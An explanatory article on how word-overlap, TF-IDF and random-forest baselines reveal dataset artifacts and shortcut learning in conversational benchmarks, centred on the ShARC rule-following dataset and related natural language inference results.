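# How Simple Baselines Expose Shortcuts in Conversational Benchmarks

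## Conversational benchmarks and the simple baselines run on them

A conversational benchmark is a fixed set of dialogues, or of questions about dialogues, with reference answers and a scoring rule. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare systems meant to follow a conversation, from customer-service programs to large language models. The scoring rule compares a system's outputs with the reference answers and usually produces a single score. A high score is evidence of understanding only if a system that does not understand the conversation would score badly. Several benchmarks have failed this condition, because programs that do little more than count words have matched or beaten neural networks on them.

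The tasks in conversational benchmarks vary a good deal. In dialogue question answering, the system reads a transcript and answers a question about it, often by picking one of a few options. In response selection, it reads the opening of a conversation and picks the reply a person gave from a list of candidates. In other benchmarks, the system labels a whole conversation or one answer in it, for example by judging whether a reply is true or harmful. In tests of conversational memory, the dialogue spans many sessions, and the system answers a question about something the user mentioned several sessions earlier.

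Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading*, introduced ShARC, a dataset that also tests whether a system can decide when to answer and when to ask for more information. They built its roughly 32,000 items from 948 snippets of rules, mostly from government websites. For each item, the system must output "yes", "no", "irrelevant" or a follow-up question. In one example, a user who works in Canada asks whether to carry on paying UK National Insurance. The rule makes this depend on how long the user has been abroad, which the user has not mentioned, so the system should ask.

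A surface baseline is a simple system that uses only visible properties of the text, such as shared words, word counts, length or position. It does not represent grammar or who did what to whom. Three surface baselines recur in work on conversational benchmarks: a word-overlap rule, a logistic regression on weighted word counts, and a forest of decision trees on hand-picked features. On the ShARC task of choosing whether to answer or ask a question, the overlap rule scored 0.791 and the forest 0.808, both higher than a convolutional neural network at 0.677.

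### How the three baselines work

This invented example follows the style of ShARC but is simplified to two possible outputs, *answer* and *ask*. The rule text is "You can claim the grant if you rent your home." A user writes "Can I claim the grant?" The right output is *ask* because the user hasn't said whether they rent.

A word-overlap rule counts the words that two texts have in common and compares the count with a threshold. Here the developer might drop function words such as "you" and "if", which leaves four words in the rule text (claim, grant, rent, home), and then compute:

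overlap = (rule words that also occur in the message) / (all rule words)

If the overlap is below 0.75, the output is *ask*; otherwise it is *answer*. This is reasonable because a condition the user has not mentioned is probably worth asking about. For "Can I claim the grant?" the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5, so the output is *ask*. If the user writes "I rent my home. Can I claim the grant?" the overlap rises to 4/4 = 1 and the output changes to *answer*. The procedure uses no training data, except perhaps to set the threshold.

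When there are several candidate answers instead of two actions, the same idea can be used to rank them. Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) introduced the sliding-window baseline with *MCTest*, a set of short stories with comprehension questions. For each candidate answer, the baseline moves a window along the story to find the stretch that shares the most words with the question and that answer combined. It then picks the candidate with the highest overlap. The benchmark's results page, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, lists this baseline, with an added measure of how far apart the matching words are, at 59.93% and 68.02% on the two test sets. An attention-based convolutional network from 2016 reached 52.9% and 63.1%. MCTest contains stories, not dialogues, but these results show that word overlap could outscore a neural reader of the time.

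The second baseline does learn from data. It begins by turning each text into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, and the usual choice of number is TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency). The value rises with the word's frequency in the text and falls with the number of texts that contain the word. In scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer*, a standard Python implementation, the default formula for a term t in a document d is:

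tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × idf(t), where idf(t) = ln[(1 + n) / (1 + df(t))] + 1

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, n is the number of documents, and df(t) is the number of documents that contain t. The ones inside the brackets prevent division by zero. The one at the end keeps a word that occurs in every document from dropping out altogether. (Textbook versions differ slightly, and scikit-learn also rescales each list to length one, which the example below leaves out.)

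Suppose the training set has four messages, and "grant" occurs in all of them, "claim" in three, "home" in two and "rent" in one. Their idf values are then 1.00, 1.22, 1.51 and 1.92. The message "Can I claim the grant?" becomes a list with 1.22 for "claim", 1.00 for "grant", and 0 for both "home" and "rent".

Logistic regression turns such a list into a probability. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set it out, the classifier multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products together with a constant b, the bias, and squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1:

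z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A word counts as evidence for the class if its weight is positive and against it if the weight is negative. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them after each example to raise the probability of the correct label. With more than two classes, each class c has its own sum z_c, and its probability is exp(z_c) divided by the total of exp(z_k) over all classes k.

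Suppose *ask* is the positive class and training produces weights of 0.4 for "claim", 0.2 for "grant", −0.8 for "home" and −1.0 for "rent", with a bias of 0.5. For the short message, z = 0.4 × 1.22 + 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.5 = 1.19, so the probability of *ask* is 0.77 and the model outputs *ask*. If the message also contains "I rent my home", then z = 1.19 − 0.8 × 1.51 − 1.0 × 1.92 = −1.94, so the probability drops to 0.13 and the model outputs *answer*.

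The third baseline, a feature-engineered forest, uses a few features chosen by a developer rather than the words themselves. Three would be enough here: the overlap score from above, the length of the message, and whether the rule contains "if" while the user has not yet answered any follow-up question. A decision tree is a flow chart of tests on such features. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, defined a random forest as a collection of trees that each cast one vote, with the most popular class winning. He trained each tree on its own random resample of the training set and let it choose among only a few randomly picked features at each branching point.

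Breiman proved that the error of a forest is at most ρ(1 − s²)/s², where s measures the accuracy of the individual trees and ρ the correlation between their mistakes. Random resamples and random features lower this correlation, so mediocre trees can add up to a good forest. Gradient-boosted trees, the other common kind of forest, grow one after another, and each new tree corrects the remaining errors.

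The example uses a forest of three very small trees. The first outputs *ask* if the overlap is below 0.75, the second if the message has fewer than seven words, and the third if the rule contains "if" and the user has not answered a follow-up question. All three vote *ask* on the short message. Only the third votes *ask* on the message with "I rent my home", so the forest outputs *answer* by majority vote.

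So far every baseline has been right twice. The table adds a message on which the right action is again to ask.

| Message | Right action | Word overlap | Logistic regression, P(ask) | Trees for *ask* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I claim the grant? | ask | 0.5 → ask | 0.77 → ask | 3 of 3 → ask |
| I rent my home. Can I claim the grant? | answer | 1.0 → answer | 0.13 → answer | 1 of 3 → answer |
| My neighbors rent their home. Can I claim the grant? | ask | 1.0 → answer | 0.13 → answer | 1 of 3 → answer |

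All three baselines fail on the example about the neighbors, because it contains "rent" and "home" and none of them identifies whose home it is. They will still score very well on a benchmark if people in the test set who mention renting are nearly always talking about themselves.

### What neural models add

A neural language model can represent a word differently depending on its neighbors and on word order, so "rent" can have one representation after "my neighbors" and another after "I". If the model was pretrained on a large body of text, it also has information that the benchmark doesn't supply, such as that a tenant is someone who rents. Conversation depends on context, word order and outside knowledge. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) illustrates the importance of order with a pair of cases. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the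 judge", while "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, though both contain the same words. A classifier that uses only word counts must give both cases the same output, so it gets one of them wrong. A test of understanding should contain enough such cases for a good neural model to score higher than the surface baselines.

Neural models do outscore word counts on some tests. *Strong Baselines for Simple Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (Mohammed, Shi and Lin, 2017) compared the two approaches at identifying the relation in a single question, such as place of birth in "Where was Sasha Vujacic born?" Logistic regression on TF-IDF values reached 72.4% and a recurrent neural network 82.3%. That ten-point gap is real, though the simple method achieved most of the network's score. When there is no gap, the score is no evidence that the neural model has learned anything the word counts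 lack. A neural model can also fail to use the word order it has access to. When McCoy and colleagues tested BERT, a leading pretrained model in 2019, on sentences that swapped subject and object, it got none of them right.

### Micro and macro accuracy

Comparisons like these depend on how the evaluator averages accuracy. Micro accuracy is the number of correct outputs divided by the number of items. Macro accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The two are equal when all classes are the same size.

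Suppose a test set has ten conversations, eight in which the right action is *answer* and two in which it is *ask*. A system that always outputs *answer* has a micro accuracy of 8/10 = 0.80, but its macro accuracy is (8/8 + 0/2)/2 = 0.50, no better than chance. Another system gets five of the eight *answer* cases and both *ask* cases right. Its micro accuracy is lower, at 7/10 = 0.70, but its macro accuracy is higher, at (5/8 + 2/2)/2 = 0.81. Which system ranks higher depends on whether we use micro or macro accuracy, and anyone who cares about follow-up questions will prefer the second system.

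Jurafsky and Martin draw the same distinction for precision and recall, two related measures, and note that the pooled figure follows the most frequent class. The distinction also matters in published results. On a ShARC sub-task with three labels, Saeidi and colleagues report a micro accuracy of 0.682 and a macro accuracy of 0.333 for logistic regression. A program that answered "neutral" to all 5,866 test items would get exactly those figures.

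### Artifacts, shortcuts and the hypothesis-only result

A dataset artifact is a pattern in the data, left by the way the dataset was made, that lets a system predict the label without the ability being tested. A shortcut is a system's decision rule that scores well on a benchmark but fails where the pattern it relies on is absent. In the example above, the artifact would be that people in the test set who write "rent" always mean themselves, and the shortcut would be the overlap rule.

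Artifacts became a common worry in language research because of a case in natural language inference. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The Stanford dataset SNLI has about 550,000 such pairs. Crowd workers read a photograph's caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Since the label describes how the two sentences relate, the hypothesis alone should reveal little about it.

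Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. The classifier labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, the classifier reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most frequent label.

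Workers wrote the hypotheses under time pressure, which left cues to the label in the text. To contradict a caption, they often added "not" or "nobody". To write an entailed hypothesis, they made the caption vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal", and for a neutral one they added a purpose. Neutral hypotheses also tended to be longer than entailed ones. Some of these patterns may come from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sample entailment for a premise about two dogs running through a field. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest markers of entailment in the data.

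In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the experiment on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Their classifier was a partial-input baseline, a model denied part of the input the task is supposed to require. (In a dialogue benchmark, the missing part could be the conversation itself.) It was a recurrent neural network, so it was not a surface baseline in the sense above. It beat the most-frequent-label rate on six of the ten datasets, with 69.0% on SNLI, and did no better than that rate on the other four. On one dataset it beat the best published system, which had access to both sentences. The largest relative gains came on the two datasets whose hypotheses were written by people.

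To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues computed for each word w and label l the share of hypotheses with that word that carry that label:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

If a word occurred in 100 hypotheses and 95 of them were contradictions, the value would be 0.95, and a classifier could usually predict the label from that word alone. They call such words give-aways.

To test whether full models also use the shortcut, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into an easy part, which fastText had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a hard part, which it had mislabeled. The strongest of three neural models with access to both sentences scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The drop suggests that artifacts contributed a good deal to the overall score. But 72.7% is far too high for a model that used only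 the hypothesis, so the network must also have learned something about the relation between the sentences.

The problem persists in newer data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on inference data written by language models. Those classifiers transferred better to other models' data than to SNLI, which suggests that the models produce similar patterns of their own. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the top cues for contradiction are still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

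A full model and a hypothesis-only one can also tie because the test is too hard for the full model, rather than too easy for the baseline. On the second round of the test in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a dataset whose writers set out to fool existing models, the full model scored 43.3% and the hypothesis-only version 42.6%. Both scores are low, and the paper attributes the tie to the difficulty of the items.

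Two years after the inference results, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argued that many apparently separate failures of neural networks, in vision as well as language, are the same failure. Its toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns the positions instead of the shapes. It does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes move to other corners.

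Decision rules differ in how well they generalize. Some fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on fresh examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both but fails when the data changes in some systematic way, while the intended solution still works after that change. A test set drawn at random from the same pool as the training set therefore cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution, however large it is. Many machine learning benchmarks use such test sets.

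Geirhos and colleagues propose, among other remedies, running baselines that lack the intended features to see whether they do better than they should. One of their examples is a model that answers questions about a movie it was never shown. They add that a strong baseline casts doubt on inferring a real ability from a dataset score, but does not prove that a neural network is incapable of that ability.

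## ShARC: a random forest and a word-overlap rule against a neural network

On ShARC, the simple baselines are as old as the data. Saeidi and colleagues published both in the same 2018 paper.

Each ShARC item has four inputs: a rule text, a user's question, a scenario that briefly describes the user's situation, and a history of earlier follow-up questions with the user's yes-or-no answers. The scenario and the history can each be empty. The system outputs an answer or a follow-up question, and the answer is "irrelevant" when the rule text has nothing to do with the user's question. In the National Insurance example, the rule covers the first 52 weeks of work abroad for an employer outside the European Economic Area, so the system also has to know that Canada is outside the area. If the history contains a "yes" to "Have you been working abroad 52 weeks or less?", the right output is "yes".

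Rules like this are hard for people too. In a user study on 100 cases, people who read the rule text were right 68% of the time, compared with 93% for people who only had to answer the correct follow-up questions.

### How Saeidi and colleagues built the data

Expert annotators read each rule text and wrote a question that could not be answered from the text alone. A crowd worker then played the assistant and asked a follow-up question. A program, which the paper calls a virtual user, replied yes or no at random, and the worker either gave the final answer or asked another question. Other workers filled in the branches that the random replies had missed, so each rule text had a complete tree of possible dialogues. The random replies also kept workers from answering "yes" too often, which they might have done if they had written both sides of the conversation.

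Every point in a tree became one item. The National Insurance tree has two follow-up questions (about the employer and about the 52 weeks) and three endings, so it yields five items. The 948 trees yielded 6,058 items.

Next, workers wrote scenarios. Each worker saw one or more question-and-answer pairs from a tree and described a person they would fit. For example, one worker saw "Are you working or preparing for work?" with the answer "no" and wrote about someone who had just lost a job. Those pairs were then removed from the history, so a system would have to work out the answers from the scenario. The instructions encouraged workers to paraphrase, and each scenario also had to fit one question from an unrelated dialogue, which added some irrelevant detail.

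A program created the irrelevant examples by pairing a rule text with a random question from a different source document and leaving the history empty. In one case, it paired a rule about motorcycle headgear for learners with the question "Can I get Working Tax Credit?" An expert checked 100 of these pairs and found that 8 were faulty. The researchers attached irrelevant scenarios in a similar way, and used TF-IDF to reject any that came from dialogues too similar to the rule's own.

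The dataset has 21,890 training items, 2,270 development items and 8,276 test items. Each source document contributes to only one of the three parts, so the rule texts in the test set are new to the system.

### Choosing between an answer and a question

The best-known comparison uses only the items with an empty scenario, 4,026 for training and 1,601 for testing. The task is to classify each item as "yes", "no", "irrelevant" or "more", which stands for any follow-up question.

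| System | Micro accuracy | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF | 0.555 | 0.511 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.677 | 0.681 |
| Hand-written heuristic | 0.791 | 0.779 |
| Random forest | 0.808 | 0.797 |

The forest got about 210 more test items right than the network. It also got about 27 more right than the heuristic, but that difference could well be chance. A system that always gave the same label would have a macro accuracy of 0.25, so none of the trained systems got its score by doing that. The forest still falls short of human accuracy, which was 93.9% on a similar choice between yes, no and a follow-up question. The human figure is slightly inflated because each person's own vote counted toward the majority that set the reference answer.

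The heuristic does more than count shared words. Saeidi and colleagues describe four things it checks:

- how many words the rule text and the question have in common
- whether the rule requires all of its conditions or any one of them
- whether the rule is negative while the question is positive, or the reverse
- what the user answered to the last follow-up question

These checks could produce the right label in several ways. A random question from another document rarely shares many words with the rule, so low overlap suggests "irrelevant". The answer is "no" if a rule requires all of its conditions and the user has just said no to one, and "yes" if any one condition is enough and the user has just said yes. The check for negatives handles rules about who will not get the National Minimum Wage, where a "yes" to the condition means a "no" to the user's question. Otherwise some condition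 is probably still open and the label is "more". The paper doesn't give the order of the checks, any thresholds, or the forest's features, so we can't tell which check accounted for most of the correct labels.

Some of this is legitimate. Working out whether a rule means "all" or "any" is part of the task as Saeidi and colleagues define it, and using a phrase such as "all of the following" to do so is fair. But in 13 of 100 cases they examined by hand, the text had no such phrase. One rule on maternity leave lists two conditions, being an employee and giving the correct notice, with neither "and" nor "or" between them, so the reader has to know that both apply.

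### Why plain word counts did so much worse

Logistic regression on TF-IDF had access to the rule text, the question and the history, yet it scored 24 points below the heuristic. The paper doesn't explain this gap, but I think the main reason follows from the formula.

Whether a question is relevant depends on whether the *same* word occurs in both texts, and a sum of fixed word weights cannot represent that. Take the word "tax", with weight u if it occurs in the question, weight v if it occurs in the rule text, and bias b. Suppose the sum should be positive (relevant) when both texts or neither contain "tax", and negative when only one does:

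- neither text: b > 0
- both texts: u + v + b > 0
- question only: u + b < 0
- rule text only: v + b < 0

Adding the first two lines gives u + v + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives u + v + 2b < 0, so no weights satisfy all four. Real items contain many words, but the same problem arises for each word. Adding the number of shared words as a feature would remove it.

The dialogue history poses the same problem. A "no" from the user decides the outcome if the rule requires every condition, but not if any one condition is enough. A decision tree can check the type of rule and then the user's last answer, while logistic regression has to give "no" the same weight in both cases. A weight learned for "pension" is also of little use on a new rule about motorcycles, whereas a count of shared words works on both.

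The convolutional network took the rule text, question and history as input in one long sequence. Such a network detects short runs of words, and the words it would need to compare can be far apart. It could in principle learn the comparison, but it had to do so from 4,026 examples, whereas the heuristic's developers wrote the comparison in by hand.

### Writing the follow-up question

When the correct response is to ask a question, the system also has to write it. Saeidi and colleagues used 1,071 items for training and 424 for testing this task, and scored the outputs with BLEU-4. BLEU-4 compares sequences of one to four words in the output with those in the reference question, and runs from 0 to 1.

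A rule-based program scored highest, at 0.344. BiDAF, a neural reader that selects a stretch of the rule text, scored 0.312, and NMT-Copy, a neural generator that can copy words from its input, scored 0.102. Returning the last sentence of the rule text scored 0.197, almost twice NMT-Copy's score. Annotators had been encouraged to reuse the rule's wording, which favors any system that copies it.

The program's narrow lead over BiDAF is weak evidence of better understanding. BiDAF can only return a piece of the rule text, while the program can turn a piece into a question, and that alone could bring its output closer to the reference. BLEU also penalizes some good questions. Zhong and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *E3*, examined 100 follow-up questions from a later neural model and found that 14% differed from the reference because the model asked about the conditions in another order, which can also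 be correct.

### A win that the most frequent label explains

In the scenario subtask, the system sees a scenario and one follow-up question, and decides whether the scenario implies a yes (entailment), implies a no (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). Logistic regression on TF-IDF had a micro accuracy of 0.682. The neural model, a decomposable attention model that matches up words between two texts, reached 0.492 after training on ShARC and 0.479 after training on SNLI. These scores are easy to misread as another clear win for the simple baseline.

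It isn't one, because a program that always answers "neutral" would score the same, as mentioned earlier. The paper gives no score for such a program, so the arithmetic here is not in the paper, but the class counts in its appendix are enough. The test set has 919 entailment items, 944 contradiction items and 4,003 neutral ones, which gives:

micro accuracy = 4,003 / 5,866 = 0.682

macro accuracy = (0/919 + 0/944 + 4,003/4,003) / 3 = 0.333

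Even allowing for rounding, a classifier with both scores labeled at most two or three of the 1,863 entailment and contradiction items correctly. About 70% of the training items are neutral as well, so "neutral" is the best guess for a model that finds nothing useful in the words. The words often don't help, since the answer was only implied in 51 of 100 scenarios that Saeidi and colleagues examined. For example, "My girlfriend is having a baby by her ex" answers the question "Are you the baby's father?", but the two share only the word "baby".

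On macro accuracy, the attention model trained on SNLI was slightly ahead, with 0.362, and the one trained on ShARC was behind, with 0.322. Guessing gives about 0.333, so no system in this comparison did much better than chance. A year later, Zhong and Zettlemoyer still repeated the claim that the hand-designed components outperform neural models, and gave this attention model as their example.

### The full task

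For the full task, which includes scenarios, Saeidi and colleagues combined their best components into a pipeline. The random forest predicts one of the four labels. If it predicts "more", the rule-based program generates a follow-up question, and the logistic regression checks whether the scenario already answers it. If the logistic regression outputs "neutral", the pipeline sends the question to the user. Otherwise, it treats the question as answered and runs the random forest again.

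The pipeline reached a micro accuracy of 0.619 and a macro accuracy of 0.689, compared with 0.448 and 0.428 for an end-to-end neural model that read all four inputs together. If the logistic regression nearly always outputs "neutral", the pipeline nearly always asks a follow-up question whatever the scenario contains, so it outperformed the neural model while making almost no use of one of the four inputs.

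Ignoring the scenarios hurt the pipeline's accuracy. If it kept the forest's accuracy of 0.808 on the 1,601 test items without a scenario, it got only about 57% of the other 6,675 right. The gap between its micro and macro scores probably comes from the irrelevant questions, which are easy to spot by word overlap. *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) counts only 502 such questions among the 8,276 test items, but they make up a quarter of the macro score.

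### Little training data and no pretraining

The neural models' poor results have two innocent explanations. The models had little training data, and they predated the large pretrained language models that soon became standard in the field.

The first explanation is plausible for the convolutional network, because its 4,026 training items came from only 628 rule texts and many were near-copies of each other. The forest learned from the same items, but used features that a person had already chosen. Saeidi and colleagues expected this objection, and replied that making better use of common sense and outside knowledge would be more practical than relying on ever larger datasets.

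The second has better evidence. On the official leaderboard for the full ShARC task, a model built on BERT reached 63.6% micro accuracy in February 2019, 19 points above the 2018 neural model. By May 2023 the best entry, BiAE, had reached 77.9%. These systems had the same ShARC training set available, so its size did not rule out higher accuracy. The 2018 network was weak, and we can infer little about neural networks in general from its defeat.

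Still, BERT beat the old pipeline by only 1.7 points, 63.6% to 61.9%, even though BERT was pretrained and could read the scenarios, which the pipeline hardly used. The leaderboard has no separate results for items without scenarios, so we can't tell whether BERT would have beaten the random forest on them.

Language models not trained on ShARC also score fairly close to the 2018 pipeline. In *NeSy-RAG*, Gann and Gertz (2026) gave two models all the information in each item, and gpt-oss:20b scored 64.1% and gpt-5-mini 69.9%. Gao and colleagues got 68.2% from JEV, a hosted model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. In *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering*, Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) reached 70.2% with a system built around Llama-3-70B, although one of its components was trained on ShARC data. These are small or older models, so the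 figures don't show the best that current AI can do.

Part of the shortfall is a real weakness. In Gann and Gertz's tests, gpt-oss:20b got 77% of the "yes" items and 85% of the "no" items right, but only 23% of those where it should have asked for more information. Another part may come from debatable reference answers. Erwin and colleagues inspected 160 of their system's errors on the development set and judged that 36% could count as correct. Several of these involved a tax exemption for goods sold to charity. The system asked whether the buyer was an eligible charity, while the reference answer was written as if that were already settled.

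Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, looked for identical inputs with different reference answers and found none in the test set and only five affected items in the training and development sets. Debatable labels can lower a score, but they don't explain the gap between the forest and the convolutional network, because both had the same labels.

A weak network also doesn't explain why the heuristic scored 0.791 when guessing gives 0.25. The heuristic's score depends on the data and would be just as high if nobody had trained a network. In *Neural Conversational QA*, Verma, Sharma and colleagues (2019) later identified four patterns in ShARC that a hand-written program can exploit, and tested whether neural models depend on them too.

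## Which regularities in ShARC the rules and the neural models used

The 2018 heuristic compared the rule with the question. Verma and colleagues found that much of ShARC can be predicted without this comparison, from the length of the conversation, the user's last reply, and which inputs are empty.

### Four patterns and where they come from

Among items whose correct output is "yes" or "no", 74.6% have an output that matches the user's reply to the last follow-up question. This mostly follows from the logic of the rules. Most ShARC rules require either all of their conditions or any one of them. If all are required, the conversation ends at the first "no" or after every reply has been "yes". If one is enough, it ends at the first "yes" or after every reply has been "no". In each case, the last reply matches the answer. Exceptions include negative rules, which reverse the match, and items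 where the decisive information is in the scenario but not the history.

The second pattern is that follow-up questions become rarer with each turn. This also comes from the task, because a rule has only so many conditions to ask about. Saeidi and colleagues count 1,071 questions in the 628 training trees when there is no scenario. A tree of yes-or-no questions always has one more ending than it has questions, so these trees have 1,699 endings. The right output at the start of every tree is a question. Across all later turns, 443 questions remain against 1,699 endings, so the right output is a question only 21% of the time.

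The third pattern is in the order of the follow-up questions. Verma and colleagues took the items with a bulleted rule and a follow-up question as the reference output, and matched questions to bullets by their longest shared stretch of text. In 62.8% of these items, the reference question was about the first bullet that the history had not covered. This happened because the workers tended to read from top to bottom. Saeidi and colleagues had worried that workers might focus on the first condition, but their virtual user randomized only the replies, so the workers still chose the order of the questions.

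The order of the questions often doesn't matter to the user. One rule lists four kinds of goods that a seller may be able to supply to a charity free of VAT, and the reference output asks about the first, equipment for making "talking" books. A question about lifeboats would have been just as good. Verma and colleagues wrote a program to find such alternatives, and it added reference questions to 183 of the 2,270 development items.

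In the last pattern, the right output is "irrelevant" 66.67% of the time when the history and scenario are both empty. This figure depends on how many irrelevant questions the dataset contains. The class shares that Verma and colleagues report imply 1,256 irrelevant training items, two for each of the 628 rule texts, and all of them have an empty history and scenario. The only other items with both empty are the 628 opening questions, so the share is 1,256/1,884. If Saeidi and colleagues had sampled one irrelevant question per rule text instead of two, the share would have been 50%.

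### A three-step program

These patterns are enough to write a program. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. If the history and the scenario are both empty, output "irrelevant".
2. If only the history is empty, ask about the first condition in the rule text.
3. Otherwise, repeat the user's last reply.

The maternity leave rule, for example, requires the user to be an employee and to give the correct notice. Without a scenario, the tree has five points.

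| History | Right output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Ask about being an employee | irrelevant |
| Employee: no | no | no |
| Employee: yes | Ask about notice | yes |
| Employee: yes. Notice: yes | yes | yes |
| Employee: yes. Notice: no | no | no |

The program is right at three of the five points and on both irrelevant questions paired with the rule, for a total of five out of seven. None of these outputs depends on what the rule says. The rule text matters only at step 2, when the user has described their situation but has not yet answered any questions.

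The program does very badly on negative rules. ShARC's data page, *Shaping Answers with Rules through Conversation*, illustrates the format with five items about a heating payment that people in Cyprus, France, Gibraltar or Greece can't get, and the program fails all five. For example, when the user has said "yes" to living in Cyprus, it outputs "yes", although the right answer is "no".

Verma and colleagues wrote a heuristic program to exploit the patterns and compared it with three neural models on the development set. BERT-QA is a question-answering model built on BERT. E3, by Zhong and Zettlemoyer, also uses BERT, but first extracts the conditions from the rule text and then estimates which ones the conversation has already covered. BiSon, from NEC Laboratories Europe, generates its output by filling in placeholders.

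| System | Micro accuracy (%) | Macro accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic program | 63.74 | 71.25 |
| BiSon | 65.95 | 70.79 |
| E3 | 67.63 | 73.79 |
| BERT-QA | 68.63 | 73.67 |

These scores are for the full task, so they can't be compared with the random forest's 0.808 from 2018, which was for items without a scenario. BERT-QA got about 111 more of the 2,270 items right than the program. BiSon got about 50 more right, but its macro accuracy was slightly lower than the program's.

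E3 even has a word-overlap rule inside it. To estimate whether an earlier question has already covered a condition, it computes:

p = shared words / words in the condition

r = shared words / words in the earlier question

overlap score = 2pr / (p + r)

In Zhong and Zettlemoyer's example, a rule about tax on pensions has the conditions "UK resident" and "UK civil service pensions", and the system has already asked "Are you a UK resident?" The first condition shares two words with that question, so p = 2/2, r = 2/5 and the score is 0.57. The second shares only "UK" and scores 0.22. The network receives these scores along with its own representation of each condition. Zhong and Zettlemoyer also tried similarity measures based on learned representations, and found that counting shared words worked best.

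### Shuffled histories

The neural models could score about the same as the program without using the same patterns. To test this, Verma and colleagues made a perturbed test set, in which a suspected shortcut no longer points to the right answer. In their History-Shuffled data, each item with more than one question in its history had a 50% chance of having those questions reordered. This changed 468 of the 2,270 development items.

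In the maternity example, suppose the user is an employee but has not given the correct notice. In the original order, the last reply is "no", which is also the right answer. If the question about notice comes first, the last reply is "yes", but the right answer is still "no". A system that works out the answer from the rule and the replies should still answer "no", while one that copies the last reply will answer "yes".

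The table also includes ShARC-Mod, a dataset with more extensive changes. Each cell gives micro and then macro accuracy.

| System | Original | History-Shuffled | ShARC-Mod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic program | 63.74 / 71.25 | 58.46 / 67.42 | 56.52 / 56.18 |
| BERT-QA | 68.63 / 73.67 | 63.39 / 69.86 | 66.04 / 70.88 |
| BERT-QA's lead | 4.89 / 2.42 | 4.93 / 2.44 | 9.52 / 14.70 |

On the shuffled histories, BERT-QA lost 5.24 points of micro accuracy and the program lost 5.28. That is about 120 items each, or roughly a quarter of the items that changed. BERT-QA therefore depended on the order of the replies about as much as a program designed to exploit it, though the two systems may have failed on different items.

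The shuffled conversations are unnatural, as Verma and colleagues concede. No sensible assistant would ask whether the user is an employee after learning that they had not given the correct notice, since the answer is already settled. A model trained only on ordinary conversations might do badly on such a history because it is unfamiliar, not because the model copies the last reply. I think this explains some of the drop, but it doesn't excuse the model much, since a person who understood the rule would find the second question pointless and still answer "no".

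A related objection is that some of the patterns also occur in real conversations, where the last reply often settles the inquiry and the assistant runs out of things to ask. Whether or not such regularities count as artifacts, a system that relies on them will still mislead people when the rule is negative. The fourth pattern is harder to defend, because users ordinarily open with a relevant question and no background, and a system that had learned this pattern would tell them that the rule has nothing to do with their question.

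### Retraining on ShARC-Mod

ShARC-Mod weakens several patterns at once. A program shuffled the history, the bullets in the rule text, or both, and gave some irrelevant questions a random scenario. It changed about 46% of the items in both the training and development sets. Verma and colleagues then retrained the neural models on the modified data, which partly answers the objection about unfamiliar histories.

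BERT-QA recovered to 66.04%, 2.6 points below its original score, while the program's score fell further. BERT-QA's lead in micro accuracy almost doubled, and its lead in macro accuracy rose from 2.4 points to 14.7. So a neural model can learn something about this task that the program lacks, at least when it can rely less on the patterns in its training data.

How much more BERT-QA learned is less clear, because much of the growth in its lead comes from the irrelevant questions. The development set has 138 of them, and 66 received a random scenario. If the program outputs "irrelevant" only when both inputs are empty, it gets all 66 wrong. Its accuracy on that class would then fall by 66/138, which lowers macro accuracy over the four classes by 12.0 points, out of a total fall of 15.1. BERT-QA's lead in micro accuracy grew by about 105 items, and up to 66 of these could be the same irrelevant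 questions. To recognize them, BERT-QA had to detect that a rule and a question are about different subjects, which the 2018 heuristic could often do by counting shared words. That leaves about 40 items as evidence that BERT-QA learned more than this.

The first version of the paper contains other signs that neural models used the patterns. Verma and colleagues trained a BERT-based model on the original data, and it output "irrelevant" only for items with an empty history and scenario. When there was a last reply and the model answered "yes" or "no", its answer matched that reply 84% of the time. The 84% figure is weak evidence, since a perfect system would also match the last reply often.

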